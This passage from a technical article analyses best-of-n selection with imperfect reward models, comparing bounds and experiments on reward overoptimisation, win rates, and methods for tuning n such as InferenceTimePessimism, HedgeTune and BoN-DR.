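where *C*_π is the coverage coefficient of the selected distribution itself. The scorer's average error on the selected answers can be as large as √(*C*_π ε²), so the penalty discourages selection where the scorer could be badly wrong. The more familiar penalty on KL divergence offers weaker protection. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that it can miss the √(*C*ε²) rate for every choice of β, and imitating it by rejection sampling can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with 1/β.

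Once n is large enough, the regret of InferenceTimePessimism is at most of order

√(*C*ε²) + β*C* + ε²/β.

Setting β to ε/√*C* makes all three terms equal to √(*C*ε²), so the method reaches the limit to within a constant factor. In the example with *C* = 10 and ε = 0.01, β is 0.003 and each term is 0.032. The method then requires on the order of 300 samples, or more with the logarithmic factor, while the best n for best-of-n was about 100.

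The bound does not get worse as n grows. The true reward can still fall if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it cannot fall below that level. But the right β depends on *C* and ε, which are usually unknown. Best-of-n would miss the limit on some problems even if both were known.

### The comparison on school mathematics

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They generated about 20,000 answers per question and averaged the results over 50 random subsets for each n. With the weakest scorer, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model called OASST, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while that of InferenceTimePessimism kept rising. The table gives the relative change in accuracy compared with a single answer, so a rise from 50% to 55% is +10%. Best-of-n used 8,192 samples, and InferenceTimePessimism used the best β.

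| Scorer | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-n | Phi-3-Mini, pessimism | Mistral-7B, best-of-n | Mistral-7B, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1% | +5.6% | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| Llama-RM | +12.1% | +12.0% | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| ARMO-RM | +13.1% | +12.4% | +63.7% | +53.2% |

The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because the researchers tuned β but not n. Even so, best-of-n did clearly better than the new method when ARMO-RM scored Mistral-7B's answers. Being cautious about top scores helps little when those scores are reliable. On one question the researchers examined in detail, using answers from another model, ARMO-RM's highest score for a wrong answer was below its highest score for a right one, so best-of-n would always get that question right with enough samples.

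When n was properly tuned, the two methods performed similarly. Huang and colleagues think this is because answers in these tests are either right or wrong. If the comparison model gives only the reference model's right answers, in the same proportions, it makes each of them more likely by the same factor. *C* and *C*∞ are then equal, and Huang and colleagues' theory predicts that tuned best-of-n will be nearly optimal. They expected a larger difference on tasks with finer grades, such as judging whole proofs. A test on 128 open-ended requests was too noisy to tell the methods apart.

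### Counting wins

Sriraman and Block argue that average true reward is often the wrong measure for open-ended tasks such as conversation or creative writing, because people compare answers to these tasks and nobody observes a numerical true reward. They instead use the win rate, the probability that the selected answer is better than a fresh answer from the reference model, with ties counting as half.

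They also judge the scorer by its pairwise error, written η here. This is the probability that the scorer and the true reward disagree about which of two answers from the reference model is better, with a partial penalty when only the scorer or only the true reward rates the two answers equal. Doubling every score changes the mean squared error but not η or the answer that best-of-n picks.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that best-of-n has a win-rate regret of at most

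*n*η + *E*ₙ,

where *E*ₙ is the part of the comparison model's probability that exceeds n times the reference model's. In the earlier example of an answer whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, *E*ₙ at n = 100 is 0.001 − 0.0001, or 0.0009. This answer made *C*∞ very large, but failing to find it costs almost nothing.

They also prove that for every selection method there is a problem on which its regret is at least of order *M*η + *E*_M, for the value of *M* that makes this sum smallest. Tuned best-of-n matches this limit up to a logarithmic factor. Like the earlier limit, this one is for the worst case, so another method may still do better on a particular problem.

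### Why both results can be true

The two bounds are easier to compare when both use the coverage coefficient. Since *E*ₙ is at most *C*/*n*, they become

| Measure of success | Bound for best-of-n | Best n | Regret at that n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average true reward | √(*n*ε²) + *C*/*n* | (*C*/ε)^(2/3) | (*C*ε²)^(1/3) |
| Win rate | *n*η + *C*/*n* | √(*C*/η) | √(*C*η) |

With *C* = 10 and both ε² and η equal to 0.0001, the best n is 100 for average reward, with regret of order 0.1, and 316 for win rate, with regret of order 0.03.

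The bounds differ because squaring shrinks moderate errors. Overrating an answer by 0.1 can lower the true reward of the chosen answer by 0.1 but adds only 0.01 to the squared error. A scorer with a small mean squared error can therefore still make many moderate errors, and best-of-n may select the answers it overrates. Pairwise error counts each wrong comparison in full, in the same units as the win rate. If the scorer's errors were always 0 or 1, squaring would change nothing, and the average reward lost to overoptimisation would also be at most *n*ε². This is another reason to expect tuned best-of-n to do well on tasks with right and wrong answers.

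A scorer can have a low pairwise error and a high mean squared error, or the reverse. A scorer that triples every true reward has no pairwise error, but its mean squared error can be large. For the reverse case, suppose half of the answers are worth 1, the rest are worth between 0 and 0.005, and the scorer makes random errors of ±0.01. Its mean squared error is only 0.0001, but its pairwise error is over 6% because it ranks some answers of nearly equal value in the wrong order.

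Which result matters more depends on the task. Win rate does not measure how much better or worse an answer is. If selection improves 95% of answers by one point and makes the other 5% worse by 100 points, the system wins 95% of comparisons, but its average reward falls by about four points. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small regret in average reward. Their result supports best-of-n for ordinary preferences between answers, but not where rare answers can do serious harm.

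They also prove that InferenceTimePessimism can do arbitrarily worse than a simpler rule of their own when success means win rate. For any factor, such as 100, there is a problem on which its regret is at least that many times larger, even with the best β. This can happen because it weights answers by their numerical scores, while only the order of the scores affects the win rate. Since win-rate regret cannot exceed 1, its regret can be 100 times larger only if the simpler rule's regret is at most 0.01.

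Sriraman and Block point out that in the experiments of Huang and colleagues, tuned best-of-n mostly outperformed InferenceTimePessimism, either by being more accurate or by needing fewer samples. They did not run new experiments. The theorem behind InferenceTimePessimism is correct, but switching to the algorithm often brought no benefit in practice, as with some of the advice that statisticians drew from their theory of boosting.

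The new theorem doesn't give useful numerical guarantees for typical reward models either. Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models to compare summaries, and these agreed with people on about 71% of held-out pairs. If we treat the human choices as the true reward, η is about 0.29 and *n*η is above 1 at n = 4. Some of the disagreement is noise in the human choices, but η would have to be far smaller for the bound to be informative at n = 100.

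### Too many samples on either measure

Both bounds contain a term that grows with n, and overoptimisation is a danger under both measures. Suppose the scorer ranks 99% of answers correctly but gives its highest scores to the worst 1%. Its pairwise error is then about 2%. The table compares the win rates of best-of-n and the simpler rule that Sriraman and Block propose. Their rule returns a random answer from the top-scoring part of the pool, here the top tenth.

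| n | Best-of-n | Random answer from the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 82% | 82% |
| 100 | 37% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 86% |

When the pool is large, best-of-n almost always returns one of the worst answers. The simpler rule returns one only about a tenth of the time, because these answers make up a tenth of the top-scoring tenth it picks from.

In general, the rule keeps the top 1/*M* of the pool, and its regret is at most of order *E*_M + *M*η + 1/*n*. More samples can only improve this bound, but someone still has to choose *M*. With a large pool, a rule that kept only the top 1% in this example would return one of the worst answers almost every time. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice where its eventual decline is acceptable, since both methods need tuning and otherwise perform similarly.

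Both results extend to win rates against another opponent, such as a stronger model. The proof requires that the opponent be at most *L* times as likely as the reference model to give any particular answer, and the overoptimisation term grows by a factor of *L*. This factor can be enormous if the opponent often gives answers that the reference model almost never produces.

### The theorem behind tuning n

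Khalaf and colleagues try to find the best n directly. Their approach relies on the claim that the true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. We have already seen one counterexample, and another shows how the claim can mislead a search for the best n.

Let *r*(*u*) be the true reward of the answer at rank *u* by score. Suppose *r*(*u*) is 1 when *u* is between 0.2 and 0.5 or between 0.99 and 0.999, and 0 everywhere else. The highest of n ranks is below *u* with probability *u*^*n*, so the average true reward of best-of-n is

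0.5^*n* − 0.2^*n* + 0.999^*n* − 0.99^*n*.

| n | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.309 |
| 6 | 0.068 |
| 10 | 0.087 |
| 250 | 0.698 |
| 5,000 | 0.007 |

The true reward falls, rises and falls again, so it changes direction twice. It also meets the theorem's only conditions, which are that it be bounded, non-negative and not zero everywhere.

The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Treating n as a continuous number, the slope of the average true reward is

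∫₀¹ *r*(*u*)(1 + *n* ln *u*)*u*^(*n* − 1) d*u*.

For any fixed *n*, the factor 1 + *n* ln *u* changes sign once as *u* increases, from negative to positive at *u* = e^(−1/*n*). Extra samples help when the rewards above this point outweigh those below it, using the weights in the integral. The proof applies a theorem about sign changes that requires the same function of *u* for every *n*. Here the function depends on *n*, and its crossing point moves from 0.37 at *n* = 1 to 0.90 at *n* = 10 and 0.996 at *n* = 250. As this point moves past separate groups of good answers, the slope can change sign repeatedly.

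The conclusion does hold if *r*(*u*) itself has at most one turning point. For a smooth *r*(*u*) with slope *r*′(*u*), integration by parts turns the expression above into

∫₀¹ *r*′(*u*)(−ln *u*)*u*^*n* d*u*.

Only *u*^*n* now depends on *n*, so the theorem about sign changes applies. The average true reward therefore changes direction no more often than *r*(*u*) does. Averages over many prompts may often have a single peak, as the gold-model curves of Gao and colleagues did, but no general theorem guarantees it.

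### Tuning with labelled answers

HedgeTune, the method of Khalaf and colleagues, starts with a set of answers that have both a score and a known true reward. It converts the scores to ranks, estimates the slope given above, and solves for the n at which the slope is zero, using a standard root-finding method. It then rounds this n to a whole number.

In the counterexample, the slope is zero near n = 6 and again near n = 255. A root-finder that starts from a small n could settle on 6, where the true reward is near its lowest value for small n, and miss the peak of 0.698. To avoid this, one can estimate the average true reward at every n up to the size of the pool, as Gao and colleagues did, and compare the values directly. The same labelled answers are enough to make these estimates.

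HedgeTune can also adjust two gentler forms of selection. Soft best-of-n returns each answer in the pool with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score). Setting λ = 0 gives a random answer, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. Best-of-Poisson draws one sample plus a random number of others, averaging μ, and returns the one with the highest score. If we express scores as ranks, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the minimum possible for its average score.

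Khalaf and colleagues first tested the methods on 60,000 answers to one prompt, after reversing the true reward among the top-scoring answers. When the reversal affected the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50. They then trained small reward models as Coste and colleagues had, and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Tuning kept the true reward near its peak in cases where it rose and then fell, but where selecting by the reward model only lowered the true reward, the best setting was not to select at all.

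The tuning happens only once, but it needs a true reward for every answer in the calibration set. A larger reward model supplied the true rewards for these roughly ten million answers. Paying people to provide them would be prohibitively expensive.

### Estimating the best n from one label per prompt

*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs far fewer labels. In its example, a car manufacturer uses another company's language model as an in-car assistant. The manufacturer has a log of requests, the assistant's single answer to each, and the user's feedback on that answer. It can request more answers from the model but cannot see their probabilities.

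The method, BoN-DR, estimates the average true reward of best-of-n in four steps:

1. For each logged prompt, draw at least *n* − 1 further answers, where *n* is the largest number under consideration. Score them, but do not label them.
2. Use a reward predictor to estimate the true reward of the winner in every possible group of n answers from the pool, and take the average.
3. Multiply the logged answer's true reward minus its predicted reward by a weight, and add the result to that average.
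4. Average these corrected estimates over all prompts.

The weight is the probability that best-of-n returns the logged answer, divided by the probability that the reference model does. If there are no repeated answers, this is *n* × *u*^(*n* − 1), where *u* is the answer's rank, which is the density from the earlier calculation of KL divergence. The weight depends only on the rank, so the extra samples are enough to estimate it. With n = 8, an answer at rank 0.9 has a weight of 3.83, and one at rank 0.5 has a weight of 0.06. If the predictor gave the first answer a reward of 0.7 and the true reward was 1, the correction for that prompt would be 3.83 × 0.3, or 1.15.

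The final estimate is correct on average even if the predictor is poor, as long as nobody used the same log to build the scorer or the predictor. But its precision falls quickly as n grows. At n = 256, the top 0.27% of answers by score, about 11 out of 4,096, carry half of the total weight.

Schweisthal and colleagues measured this loss of precision in a simulation with 4,096 labelled answers and a deliberately faulty predictor. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, the 95% confidence intervals were on average 0.05 wide at n = 8 and 0.46 wide at n = 256. They contained the true value about as often as they should, 95% and 94% of the time. Without the correction, the predictor's estimate was wrong by 0.37 at n = 256.

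There are two ways to choose n from the estimates. The simpler rule takes the n with the highest estimated true reward. The more cautious rule calculates, for each candidate n, a lower confidence limit on the improvement over a single answer, and takes the n with the highest limit. If no limit is above zero, it uses a single answer instead of best-of-n. With enough logged prompts, the probability that the cautious rule does worse than a single answer is at most the chosen error rate, such as 5%. With fewer prompts, this bound is only approximate.

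The researchers also tested the method on GSM8K, with 512 stored answers to each of 1,319 test questions. Labelling every answer, as HedgeTune requires, would take about 675,000 labels, while labelling one answer per question takes 1,319. For three reference models and two scorers, BoN-DR's estimates closely tracked the accuracy calculated from all the stored answers. At n = 256, a version without the predictor gave intervals 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide as BoN-DR's.

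One of the scorers, a reward model from the OASST family, led to overoptimisation. With this scorer and answers from Qwen3.5-4B, always using 256 samples often gave lower accuracy than a single answer, as did choosing n by the predictor alone. Both new rules did much better, and the cautious rule made fewer harmful choices than the simpler one. Each rule chooses one n for all prompts, so best-of-n can still do worse than a single answer on some prompts.
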